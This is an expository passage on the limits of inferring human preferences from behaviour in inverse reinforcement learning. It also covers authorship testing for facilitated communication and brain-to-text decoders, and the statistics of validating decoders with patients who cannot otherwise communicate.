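In the tea example, suppose values range from −1 to 1. If the robot brings tea and the second row of the table is true, the woman gets −1 when she could have had 1, which is a regret of 2, the largest possible. A robot that tosses a coin gives her 0 on average, so its average regret is never more than 1. Without any assumption about the planner, tossing a coin is the best protection against the worst case, even though it ignores everything the robot has observed about her. This result covers only the worst case and doesn't estimate how badly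 a typical robot would do. The second row is very unlikely on any sensible view of the woman, but that view has to come from something other than her choices.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann found that pairs that look contrived, such as those with an anti-rational planner, are among the simplest when simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well, but by this measure that preference doesn't rule out the contrived pairs.

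Their argument starts from a program that describes any pair that fits. Adding one short instruction, "run the planner on the reward function", turns it into a program for the behaviour. A pair therefore can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But one can also go from the behaviour to a contrived pair in a few short steps:

- For the indifferent pair, set the reward to zero and have the planner produce this behaviour regardless.
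- For the rational pair, give a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does and 0 for anything else.
- For the anti-rational pair, reverse the signs of the rational one.

All three are therefore at most a few instructions longer than the shortest possible description. In this form, the rational pair is also contrived, because it treats everything she does as what she wanted, including any mistakes.

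A believable account of a person has to include her mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. Such an account would have to explain how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also depend on judgements about what is rational, and people differ on these. In one study, participants disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

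Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a believable pair is more complex than the contrived ones, but they support this only with examples like these. They establish more firmly that a believable account of the woman and its exact opposite are about equally simple, because reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function takes one short instruction.

One objection is that program length depends on the programming language, so the believable pair could have the shortest program in a specially designed language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and their results apply only to languages that can express the basic steps briefly. But designing a language to favour the believable pair would require already knowing which pair that was. Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting a program's running time leaves the indifferent pair as simple as before. Requiring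 the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three contrived pairs but allows mixtures of them.

### What the usual models can recover

In practice, engineers make assumptions about the planner, usually that people are optimal or noisily rational. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows what unlimited data would reveal if such an assumption were exactly right, and what happens if it is slightly wrong.

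If the person is noisily rational, the data are enough to rank all possible ways of behaving in that environment from best to worst. If she is perfectly optimal, they show which ways are best but usually not how the others rank. This is because how often someone takes her second choice shows how close it comes to her first, and a perfectly optimal person never takes a second choice, so her behavior doesn't provide that information.

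The remaining ambiguity does no harm while the environment stays the same. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that choices depend only on differences between the available actions. If a change to the reward function makes every option in a situation better or worse by the same amount, the behaviour doesn't change.

Problems arise when a robot uses the inferred reward function under other conditions. Most models discount the future by multiplying a reward's value by a fixed number below 1 for each step of delay. Suppose this number is 0.9 for the carer. Add 9 points to her reward function for entering the hall and subtract 10 for leaving it one step later. The later loss is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 when she enters, so the two cancel. She behaves as before, so the data can't show whether her reward function includes these extra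 points.

If a robot uses the same reward function with a discount of 0.89, the 10-point loss is worth only 8.9, so every trip through the hall earns 0.1 points. If the amounts are 9,000 and 10,000 instead of 9 and 10, they still cancel for the carer, but the robot earns 100 points per trip. That could easily outweigh everything she cares about, so the robot would keep taking the tea through the hall.

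Skalse and Abate proved that failures like this are possible however small the difference in discounting, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. They proved the same for any change in how the environment responds to actions, such as taping down the rug. They measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank behaviour the same way, to 1, where they differ as much as possible. Two reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well can differ by 1 in the new conditions.

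A wrong assumption about the person can do similar damage. In the noisily rational model, the ranking stays correct if β, the rationality coefficient, is wrong, but not if any other assumption is. With unlimited data, a wrong β changes only the scale of the rewards. With only a few joystick movements to learn from, it can also make the software too confident. The model tolerates more error if the aim is only to find the best course of action, because it then gives the right answer for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other. But if the software's assumptions about discounting or how the environment works are even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function can differ from the true one by at least half the scale on which the difference is measured.

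These are worst cases. A sensible learner would probably never propose 9,000 points for entering a hall, and Skalse and Abate's theorems don't establish how often such errors occur. Skalse and Abate also proved that a tiny error in the observed behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function, but they note that their proof covers only people who hardly care about any outcome.

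Research from 2025 and 2026 has made these limits more precise but has not removed them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that the ambiguity does not come from any particular estimation method. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general kinds of situation and action, and adds that behaviour does not limit the rewards for situations the person never gets into. For example, if a carer never drops a cup, her behaviour may not show how much she would mind dropping one.

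One common remedy is a normalisation, a rule that picks one reward function from all those that fit the data. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* uses one. The rule gives the software a single answer, but it is a convention and adds no evidence about the person. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead adds assumptions about the structure of the reward function, for example that it is zero in most situations. If such an assumption is true of a given person, it adds real information about what they want.

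Other work sets an easier goal than finding the true reward function. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward function that would lead a player to respond to others in nearly the same way as the true one would. Even then, some levels of accuracy can be impossible to reach if the players are only observed using one fixed pair of strategies.

### The unused gym membership

Another problem with discounting by a fixed factor is that people may not do it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) cites behavioural research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. Under this rule, a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how impatient the person is. The weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly as t increases.

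In their example, k is 1. A gym membership costs 1 point, exercising one step later costs 16, and the benefits a step after that are worth 30. Before she joins, the whole plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so it seems worth buying the membership. Once she has it, exercising is one step closer and is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

so she goes home. Software that assumes a fixed discount factor can't represent this change of mind. If she renews the membership every year and never exercises, the software will tend to infer that she enjoys owning it.

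A person who discounts in this way might also stick to her first plan and exercise, or foresee that she will change her mind and never join. Skalse and Abate modelled all three types. They proved that in nearly every environment, her behaviour leaves the reward function too ambiguous to work out what she would do if she discounted differently, even if the software has the right type and discount function. So watching her can't settle what would be best for her if she weighed the future consistently. It is also unclear which wish the software should serve, since whether she is better off exercising or going home has no single answer.

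### Replies, and what each one assumes

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the no-free-lunch result applies to these judgments too, so people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which wants are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. One might be that people usually want what they reach for, unless they regret it afterwards. The ReFIT method makes such an assumption when it treats someone moving a cursor as wanting to go straight to the target. These assumptions may well be right, but the behaviour we use them to interpret can't confirm them.

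Looking at how a person reaches a choice may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, he has been betting confidently, and she calls, which ends the hand. If she wants money, she called because her cards made a win likely. If she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win, she called because his confidence suggested he had the better hand. The two goals are exact opposites here, yet they lead to the same action. Someone who could see whether she had worked from her cards or from Bob's behaviour could tell which goal she had.

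Armstrong and Mindermann point out that observing internal signals helps settle what a person wants only if one knows what the signals stand for. Brain implants record such signals, but their decoders learn what the signals stand for from labelled examples, and the labels already assume what the person was trying to do.

Another reply is to combine several kinds of evidence, which Skalse and Abate suggest may be fruitful. One source is behaviour in more environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently varied environments allow an inferred reward function to carry over to new ones, even when it isn't fully identified. These results assume the model of the person is correct, so they help more with the rug than with the habit of drinking tea.

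Another source of evidence is what she says when asked. Asking is usually the best approach, but speaking is also behaviour, so the no-free-lunch result applies to her answers too. The anti-rational woman in the table would also say "tea, please" while wanting water. Asking helps if the person is sincere and knows her own mind, or at least if her words and actions don't go wrong in the same way. Most people meet this condition most of the time, but it is doubtful for someone whose answers pass through the same decoder as her choices.

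Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn how a person plans instead of specifying it in advance. Learning the planner could give better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. But a planner that software can learn only approximates exact planning, and the loss from that approximation was far larger than the gain from learning the planner. They concluded that systems will need a middle ground between flexible learning and what psychologists already know about human biases.

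Learning the planner also requires assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann name two in describing what appears to be an early version of this work. One is that the person is close to noisily rational. The other is that the software can learn from examples of her planning, which would require tasks where someone already knows the goal. The second seems safer for a patient who can still do cued tasks, but her biases would have to be the same when she chooses for herself.

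*Human irrationality* showed in simulations that the wrong model of a person can do very badly, but also that biased behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour if the software models the bias correctly. In one simulation, drivers had one of four sets of preferences, which differed in how much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned far ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their preferences. Among short-sighted drivers, those who cared a lot about speed tried to overtake by going off the road, while the rest merged. For the short-sighted drivers, software that modelled the bias typically gave the true preferences a probability of about 50%. For the far-sighted drivers, the probability was about 25%, no better than guessing among the four sets.

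This result depends on knowing what kind of bias the person has. When the software modeled biased people as rational but noisy, its inferences could be worse than keeping the prior. In many cases it did much better than that model when it assumed the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength. *Human irrationality* tested this only on simulated people with one bias at a time, whereas real people have a mixture of biases that nobody has fully catalogued.

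It may also be possible to work with the ambiguity instead of removing it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an agent might take in new conditions, given what its past behaviour leaves open. For the carer and the taped rug, the possible actions would include both crossing the rug and going around it. This is less useful than a single prediction, but it reflects what the data support.

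### What a good prediction score can validate

Developers often test a model of behaviour on held-out data, which are choices they kept out of training. Suppose a model correctly predicts the woman's drink on 95 of 100 held-out afternoons. This is good evidence that it will predict her next choice in similar conditions, and developers should reject a model that does much worse. For some purposes, such as having the kettle ready when she is about to make tea, this is enough, because it doesn't matter why she makes it. Skalse and Abate likewise say that when software is meant to imitate a person, the reward function it infers doesn't have to match what she really wants.

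But the score tests the planner and the reward function only in combination. If a developer reverses the signs of both, the model still gets 95 out of 100, and a robot that acts on the reversed reward function will bring her the wrong drink. The score can't confirm the assumption about her rationality either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a common model of noisy choice can fit any behaviour in which every action has some chance of being chosen. The model can therefore fit her behaviour perfectly and still infer rewards that differ from her own if she doesn't choose the way it assumes.

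A harder test is to change the conditions and predict what the carer will do before she does it, such as whether she will cross the taped rug. Years of watching ordinary afternoons couldn't provide this test. If the model predicts correctly, that rules out explanations that predict something else in the new conditions. It can't rule out the reversed pair, which makes the same predictions as the model in every condition.

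A direct test would compare the inferred reward function with the true one. *Human irrationality* used simulated people partly because researchers have no access to a real person's reward function. Researchers could ask people what they want, but this would not reveal researchers' mistakes about the biases in people's actions or answers.

A decoder's score on held-out sentences from a cued task is a different kind of evidence, because it measures how well the decoder recovers a goal that someone else already knows.

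## How can anyone tell whether a message came from the person?

A decoder can score well in a cued task even if the right words don't come from the person. A helper who knows the answer can supply them, and a language model can sometimes guess them. Outside the test room, it is harder to tell whether a message came from the person, because only the person knows what the right words are.

Suppose a woman with a speech implant is in her kitchen, and the screen shows "I want the pen". The software might have produced the same sentence from random noise, so that the sentence doesn't depend on her. The sentence might depend on her brain activity but not match what she meant, because she attempted to say "pan" and the software's prior outweighed the signal. Or it might match the words in her head, but she was only thinking them and didn't mean to send them. A test can settle one of these points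 without settling the others.

An authorship test mainly checks whether the output depends on the person. The tester withholds information from the helper or the system and checks whether the output still contains it. The best-known of these tests date from the 1990s and involved human helpers.

### Twelve people and nine helpers

In facilitated communication, a facilitator supports the hand or arm of a disabled person, who points to letters on a keyboard. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* (Faure, Legou and Gepner, 2021) traces the method to Rosemary Crossley's work with Australian teenagers with cerebral palsy in the 1970s and 1980s. Facilitators later used it with autistic people and people with intellectual disabilities, some of whom unexpectedly seemed able to write fluent sentences. Much could depend on these messages. A court let one girl leave her institution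 and go to school after she typed that she wanted to. In the United States, several people typed allegations of sexual abuse.

Staff at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in New York State took up facilitated communication in 1991. Douglas Wheeler and three colleagues then ran a study there, published in 1993, which they expected to support the method. The blog post *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, on a site that campaigns against the method, describes the procedure in detail. The 12 participants were the centre's most competent users, and nine of them reportedly typed full sentences or held long conversations. The nine facilitators firmly believed in the method.

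The researchers showed the participants pictures of everyday objects and asked them to type what they saw. In one condition, the facilitator supported the participant's hand but couldn't see the picture. In another, the participant typed without physical help. In the third, the participant and the facilitator each saw a picture, sometimes the same one and sometimes a different one.

Without help, the participants couldn't do the task. According to the study's abstract in SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts*, when the participant and facilitator saw different pictures, the only correct labels were for the facilitator's picture. For example, if the participant saw a cup and the facilitator saw a hat, the typed word might be "hat" but was never "cup". The blog post counts 180 trials with no clear correct response to the participant's picture. That total presumably excludes trials where both saw the same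 picture, since pairs sometimes labeled those correctly.

Showing the participant and the facilitator different pictures is more informative than hiding the picture from the facilitator. If the facilitator can't see the picture and the answer is wrong, the participant may have been nervous or unable to spell. But if the typed word names something only the facilitator saw, the information must have come from the facilitator.

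The facilitators apparently didn't know they were doing this. The usual explanation, described in *Authorship in facilitated communication* (Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, 2014), is that facilitators make small movements without noticing them, as people may do at a séance. The facilitator feels a hand moving towards the letters and thinks the other person is moving it.

This also explains why ordinary use didn't reveal the problem. Before the study, the facilitators asked the participants if they would take part, and all of them typed that they would. The researchers also got permission from parents, guardians or a committee, because they could not rely alone on typed consent that came through the method they were about to test.

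### Tests in familiar surroundings

Other researchers found much the same. In a second 1993 study, whose abstract SUNY Cortland also reproduces, Eberlin and colleagues tested 21 people before and after 20 hours of training. Some facilitators reported new abilities during training, but no participant showed unexpected literacy when the facilitator could neither see nor hear the questions. An abstract on the website Behaviorist Book Club describes a test of 23 people where they normally used the method, with facilitators they had chosen. A researcher showed each person a picture and named it aloud while the facilitator was out of the room. None of the 23 could then label the pictures accurately.

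The method might still work for somebody the researchers hadn't tested. Saloviita and colleagues therefore studied all 11 pupils with whom two schools in a Finnish city regularly used it, the only schools in the city known to do so. Based on what six of the children had typed with a facilitator, school staff considered them to be of normal or superior intelligence.

The school's own speech therapist ran the tests. When the facilitator knew the right answer, 81 of 100 answers were correct. When the facilitator didn't know it or, in eight cases, couldn't see the keyboard, 3 of 190 were correct or partly correct.

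In one task, a child saw a picture of a sleeping rabbit while the facilitator had only the word "sleeps". Three of the typed answers described a sleeping girl, a fourth was just "sleeps", and none mentioned a rabbit. In a reading task, the child and the facilitator sometimes saw different words, and the facilitator's word appeared in 35 of 72 answers.

The therapist also asked the children to type their own names while the facilitators kept their eyes closed. The facilitators knew the names, so this tested whether the children could guide the typing themselves. None of them succeeded. One boy who could write his five-letter name with a pen typed five letters that weren't in it. The therapist then quietly turned the keyboard face down. Two children turned it back over, but the other seven kept tapping on the blank side.

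Two of the children could read and write single words alone, and both did worse with help. Working alone, one girl typed "teddy eats honey" correctly except for a missing space, but she typed nonsense about the same picture when a facilitator supported her hand.

The study had weaknesses. The facilitators closed their eyes instead of wearing blindfolds, and people who knew what the facilitator had seen did most of the scoring. But peeking would probably have increased the number of correct answers. Someone who didn't know the conditions rescored about a quarter of the answers and agreed with 99% of the original scores.

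### Objections to the tests

Heyworth, Chan and Lawson (2022), in *Perspective*, argue that these tests are unfair to autistic people. They say that an unfamiliar room and a strange task can cause anxiety and sensory overload, and that researchers who expect failure may design tests that produce it. They count about 40 quantitative studies against facilitated communication and more than 100 peer-reviewed articles in its favour.

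The number of studies matters less than whether they controlled what the facilitator knew. Saloviita and colleagues found that, since 1999, every study with controlled trials had gone against the method, while every observational study had supported it. Faure and colleagues cite a few controlled studies, mostly older, that favoured it in some cases. Those studies leave open the possibility that it works for some people, but they don't show that it worked for anyone who failed a test.

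Anxiety could explain why a child fails to name a ball, but not why the same child, in the same room, succeeds when the facilitator can see the ball. Supporters have also suggested that autistic people have trouble finding a particular word on demand. Saloviita and colleagues allowed for this by accepting approximate answers and asking for descriptions as well as names, but the results didn't improve. Neither explanation accounts for why the facilitator's words appear in the child's answers.

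Failing such a test doesn't show that someone has nothing to say, and the objections are stronger when the tests are used to claim that. Heyworth and colleagues cite research in which language-based tests underestimated the intelligence of autistic people who don't speak. They also point out that some people who began with facilitated communication now type without physical support. Typing alone, with nobody cueing, is good evidence that the person wrote the message. It doesn't show who wrote their earlier messages, but it is a reason to keep looking for a way for each person to communicate without a helper's hand.

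Rejecting a message that came from the person silences them, but accepting one that came from the facilitator also silences them and replaces their wishes with someone else's. Four of the Finnish children sometimes resisted facilitation, by force or by spitting and kicking. This resistance may have been a clearer message than anything typed on the keyboard. After seeing the results, one school stopped using the method and the other continued.

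### Whose finger moved, and whose style is it?

Some researchers have looked for evidence of authorship without hiding anything from the facilitator. Faure and colleagues attached motion sensors to the index fingers of a 17-year-old autistic boy and his facilitator. Even when she held his hand, his finger usually started to move before hers. As she moved her support from his hand to his forearm and then his elbow, he typed more slowly and contributed more of the movement. The researchers conclude that he was at least a co-author.

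This is good evidence that he wasn't passive. But he could already type about 50 words by himself, and the sensors measured only who moved first. A facilitator could cue a letter with a glance or a change in pressure, and the other person's finger would still move first. Showing the two of them different pictures would have tested more directly who was choosing the letters.

In *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text*, Nicoli, Pavon and colleagues (2023) used stylometry, which identifies writers by measurable habits such as how often they use common words. They collected texts from two Italian centres, where users had been writing with facilitators for more than ten years. If the facilitators were the only writers, the style of texts written with the same facilitator should not vary systematically by user.

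In the first study, the researchers split each user's text into two halves in several ways and measured how similar all the halves were to one another. Every user at a centre had the same facilitator, yet a user's two halves almost always resembled each other more than they resembled anyone else's. The one exception was a user whose halves matched two other people's when the researchers compared three-letter sequences.

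The second study used 28 texts by ten users, each of whom had worked with at least two of seven facilitators. The texts grouped mainly by facilitator, but the user also had an effect. On a scale from 0 (most similar) to 2 (least similar), the average distance was 0.89 between texts that shared only a user, 0.89 between texts that shared only a facilitator, and 1.10 between texts that shared neither.

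Nicoli and colleagues conclude that the user and the facilitator write the texts together. They also say that stylometry can't establish whose thoughts a text expresses or whether a message fully reflects what the user intended.

The user's "style" might also come from the facilitators, who might write differently for each person according to how they imagine that person would talk. Nicoli and colleagues consider this unlikely, because a facilitator would have to maintain as many as ten styles, and later facilitators would have to copy the user's habits without copying the first facilitator's. However, the comparison used the 1,000 most frequent words, which probably included words about particular subjects. If so, texts about the same person's family, health and hobbies would share some vocabulary no matter who wrote them.

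Even if the stylistic traces do come from the users, they show only that the users influenced the text in some way. The 1993 test could show whether a specific piece of information came from the user, which a resemblance in style can't do for any sentence. The resemblance therefore doesn't outweigh a failed test when the message is an accusation or a request for different medication.

### A language model as the helper

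A language model can supply words much as a facilitator can. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this on systems that try to turn electroencephalography (EEG), a recording of electrical activity from the scalp, into sentences. The recordings came from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. A neural network converted the recordings into a form that BART, a language model already trained on ordinary text, could use to write a sentence.

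Earlier studies reported good scores for such systems, but many used teacher forcing in the evaluation. A language model generates one word at a time, each based on the words before it. Those earlier words are normally the model's own, but with teacher forcing, the evaluation software replaces them with the correct ones at every step.

Suppose the correct sentence is "I want the pan". With teacher forcing, the software gives the model the correct earlier words before each guess, whatever the model guessed before. The model gets "I" before it guesses the second word, "I want" before the third, and "I want the" before the last. A wrong guess therefore can't cause errors later in the sentence, and "the" is a likely guess after "I want" even without any brain data. Teacher forcing is a sensible way to train a model, but a person who can't speak has no correct words to feed into it. Using it in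 a test is like letting the facilitator see most of the picture.

Jo and colleagues trained and tested the systems on EEG and on random numbers, in all four combinations. They scored the output with BLEU-1, which roughly measures the percentage of output words that also appear in the correct sentence. These are the results for the BART system on one of the two sets of reading data:

| Trained on | Tested on | BLEU-1 with teacher forcing | BLEU-1 without teacher forcing |
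|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.34 | 13.87 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.69 | 14.22 |

The system in the last row never received brain data, yet it does slightly better than the system in the first row, which had EEG throughout. The second row is the closest to an authorship test. There, a system trained on EEG is tested without it, and the score doesn't fall. Teacher forcing almost triples the scores for both EEG and noise.

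One participant read a review that described a film as neither particularly good nor monstrous. Without teacher forcing, the system trained and tested on EEG wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946," and the one trained and tested on noise wrote that he had studied at the University of Virginia. Both sentences are fluent, but neither is related to the review. The scores of about 14 probably come mostly from common words that appear in many sentences.

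T5, another language model, gave a slightly different result. Trained on EEG and tested without teacher forcing, it scored 16.64 on EEG and 15.42 on noise. On the second set of reading data, the scores were 16.76 and 15.70. These differences might be a weak effect of the brain signal. But T5 trained and tested on noise scored 15.54 and 16.26 on the two datasets, so any benefit from using EEG in both training and testing was small, and the reported scores have no error margins.

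These results cover particular models and recordings, so they don't show that EEG contains no information about language, and they don't automatically apply to implants. The implant decoder that Willett and colleagues described got about four out of five phonemes right before a language model revised its output, which would be very hard to do from noise. Published results for any decoder are much easier to interpret if they include its accuracy before the language model is applied or a noise baseline.

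### Does COFETT show that EEG-to-text can work?

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, accept that existing systems do no better than noise on the older recordings, but blame the recordings. EEG changes with tiredness, attention and the position of the electrodes, so the same sentence can produce quite different signals on different days. In the older data, nobody read the same sentence in more than one session, so a model had little chance to learn which part of the signal stayed the same.

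The new COFETT benchmark contains recordings of two people over eight days. In each trial, a participant read a sentence word by word and then silently recalled it, as if about to say it. The participants repeated each sentence from the first four days four times and each sentence from the last four days 16 times.

The researchers also changed the score. Their models convert the EEG into an embedding instead of text. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a sentence's meaning, so sentences with similar meanings have similar lists. The score is the correlation between the model's list and the list for the correct sentence. All eight models scored higher with EEG than with noise, and the best scored 17.13% with EEG and 6.51% with noise. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that decoding text from EEG without teacher forcing is feasible.

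The result suggests that the recordings contain some information about which sentence the person was recalling, but it is far from showing that a system could write down what someone wants to say. In tests on the new recordings without teacher forcing, the best model's written output had a BLEU-1 score of 16.23 with EEG and 16.04 with noise, so by that measure the problem Jo and colleagues found remains.

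Another difficulty is that, in the analysis of how performance grows with more data, the test recordings were the 15th and 16th repetitions of sentences whose earlier repetitions could be in the training data. A model could do well by recognising repeated sentences without being able to decode new ones. Training on additional sentences from outside the test set did not improve performance further.

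Zhang and colleagues also replaced the repetitions with new sentences while keeping the total recording time the same. The best model's score with EEG fell from 17.13% to 6.96%, close to its score with noise. They take this as evidence that repetition helps a model cope with unstable signals. One would also expect this drop if the model had learned to recognise familiar sentences. Testing on repeated recordings of sentences absent from the training data would help separate the two explanations.

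A direct comparison of the signals suggests that the sentence has only a weak effect on them. On one measure, recordings that a person made close together in time were 21.74% similar when the sentence was the same and 21.48% similar when it was different. For recordings made on different days, the figures were 18.27% and 17.70%. Between the two participants, recordings of the same sentence were slightly less similar than recordings of different ones. On a second measure, recordings of the same sentence were more similar in all three comparisons, but the differences between people and between days were mostly larger than the differences between sentences.

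For all eight models, the embedding score with noise is identical to two decimal places on the old data and on COFETT. Separate tests would be very unlikely to match so exactly, because the two datasets contain different sentences in different languages. The researchers may have run the noise test once and used the result for both. If so, COFETT has no noise baseline of its own, and the gap between 17.13% and 6.51% is less certain.

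Even with a proper noise baseline, a score above noise would show only that the output depends on something in the recording, not that it depends on the imagined speech. Replacing the recording with random numbers removes the imagined speech along with everything else, including any eye movements left after cleaning and any lingering memory of the words on the screen. A stricter test would swap in the same person's recording of another sentence, much as Li and colleagues gave their robot neural activity from a trial with a different target.

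Zhang and colleagues estimate that each sentence would have to be repeated about 700 times before EEG matched its text as closely as translations of a sentence match each other. They get this number by extending a straight line far beyond their data, and they say that it ignores diminishing returns. Even if the estimate is right, people don't repeat every sentence hundreds of times when they decide what to say.

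### Words that the person was only thinking

An implant's decoder can also pick up more than the person intends to communicate. Erin Kunz and colleagues examined this risk in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, the study of silently imagined sentences. According to the Cell Press summary on Neuroscience News, this inner speech could be decoded on command with up to 74% accuracy. Using inner speech could make an implant more comfortable for someone who finds attempted speech tiring.

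A decoder can also pick up inner speech that the person didn't mean to share. According to the paper's highlights, reproduced in MindBlog's *A brain-computer interface that reads inner thoughts* (2025), attempted speech, inner speech and heard speech share a representation in the motor cortex. A decoder built for one may therefore respond to another. The researchers could decode some aspects of private inner speech while participants did mental tasks such as counting. If someone silently counts to seven and a computer voice says "seven", the output depends on her brain activity and matches what she was thinking, but she never meant to say it. A noise baseline wouldn't reveal this error, because the decoder is using her signal.

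Inner speech is still hard to decode accurately, which limits the risk for now. Krasa, one of the researchers, says in *An inner-speech decoder reveals some mental privacy issues* that the error rates were too high for regular use. He thinks the main limitation may be the number of electrodes and how precisely they record. Better hardware would make the device more useful, but it would probably also make private speech easier to decode.

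The researchers tried two safeguards, which the highlights describe as able to prevent a speech implant from decoding private inner speech. One is to train a decoder for attempted speech to ignore inner speech, using examples of inner speech for which the correct output is nothing. This suits only people who communicate by attempting to speak, because the decoder would also ignore the words that someone who relies on inner speech wanted to send.

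For those users, the researchers tested a decoder that stays locked until the person silently says a keyword, a phrase they would rarely think by chance, such as "Chitty Chitty Bang Bang". The study's dataset includes trials in which a participant imagined sentences with and without the keyword at the start. According to MDLinx's *Breakthrough tech translates thoughts to speech*, the system recognised the keyword with 98.75% reliability in one participant.

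That is one error in 80. If a person unlocked the decoder 20 times a day and it missed the keyword at that rate, she would have to repeat it about once every four days, which is a small nuisance. Unlocking when she hadn't thought the keyword would be worse, because her private thoughts could then appear on a screen or come out of a loudspeaker. The 98.75% figure doesn't give the rate of false unlocks over a day of ordinary thinking. Measuring that would require long periods in which the person uses inner speech freely but doesn't want to communicate.

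The keyword also can't confirm that the person wants to send each sentence that follows it. A user might unlock the decoder to ask for water and then start thinking about the visitor in the room. She would need a reliable way to lock it again, or a chance to approve each sentence before anyone else saw or heard it. If she could only give that approval through the same electrodes, a decoding error could be taken as approval and the sentence sent anyway.

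## How is a decoder tested on a person who has no other way to communicate?

When a patient cannot move or speak, examiners first test the decoder on messages whose correct content they already know, checking whether it recovers them more often than guessing would. If it does, they have some grounds for believing later messages, when only the patient knows what was meant.

### Signals, questions and words

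Suppose the woman who wanted tea or water has lost all movement, and a decoder reads one brain signal as yes and another as no. In a cued task, an examiner tells her which signal to send, in random order, and counts how often the decoder's reading matches the instruction. Success shows that she can follow the instruction and produce two signals that the decoder can tell apart. She might still be unable to use them to answer a question.

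A known-answer test asks about facts on record, such as "Is your sister called Anna?" The person has to understand the question, recall the fact and remember which signal means yes, so a run of right answers is better evidence of communication than a run of matched signals. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because she may have dozed off or misheard. Half the questions should have the answer no, since a decoder stuck on yes would get a perfect score if every answer were yes. Whoever operates the decoder shouldn't know the answers, because they could unintentionally influence the result, as a facilitator who sees the picture can.

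In copy spelling, the examiner chooses a word and the patient spells it. The locked-in man's speller had 30 options, so a decoder picking evenly at random would produce a given five-letter name about once in 24 million attempts. One copied name is stronger evidence than a session of yes/no questions. Copying a name is also much harder than answering yes or no, so a patient with a usable but noisy signal may fail.

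### How easily guessing passes

Suppose the decoder gets 8 of 10 yes/no answers right. Ten guesses can come out in 1,024 equally probable patterns of right and wrong. Of these, 45 have exactly eight right, 10 have nine right and 1 has all ten right:

P(at least 8 of 10) = (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 5.5%

A score of 16 out of 20 is also 80%, but guessing produces a score that high or higher only about 0.6% of the time (6,196 of 1,048,576 possible answer patterns).

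These figures apply to a single block of questions. If the examiners run ten blocks of ten questions, the probability of getting at least 8 right by guessing in at least one block is about 43%. With ten blocks of 20 questions and a pass mark of 16, it is about 6%. Examiners can easily repeat blocks until the patient passes one, without meaning to cheat, because each retry is reasonable by itself. They might try again after lunch because the patient seems tired, or start over after adjusting the equipment. They can avoid the problem by fixing the number of blocks in advance and reporting them all, or by treating the block that passed as practice and running a new one as the test.

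A short test with a strict pass mark can also fail people who are communicating. If the woman answers 70% of questions correctly on average, she will reach 16 out of 20 in only about 24% of blocks. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 60, she would pass about 99% of the time, and guessing would pass about 3% of the time. However, a very ill person may not be able to attend to 100 questions.

The calculation for guessing assumes that each answer is independent and has an even chance of being right. A permutation test makes fewer assumptions. The examiners leave the recordings unchanged, shuffle the yes and no labels across trials, and repeat the analysis many times. Because the shuffled labels carry no information, the results show what the analysis produces by chance.

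Suppose five of ten questions have the answer yes, and the decoder outputs five yeses and gets 8 of the 10 right. The labels can be arranged in 252 ways, and 26 of these, or 10.3%, would give a score of 8 or more. This is higher than the 5.5% for ten independent coin flips because every wrong yes now comes with a wrong no, which makes scores of 7 and 9 impossible and a score of 8 more common.

Shuffling doesn't protect against a badly designed test. If all the yes questions came in the morning and all the no questions in the afternoon, a decoder could score well by picking up her tiredness, and the score would still beat nearly all the shuffled ones. The questions themselves have to come in random order.

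### Six questions in a scanner

Monti, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2010), in *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness*, tried known-answer questions on a patient who could not respond at the bedside. They began with 54 people who showed little or no sign of awareness after brain damage. The researchers placed each person in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen across the brain, and asked them to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, moving around a familiar place. These two kinds of imagery activate different brain areas in healthy people. Five patients produced the expected activity when asked.

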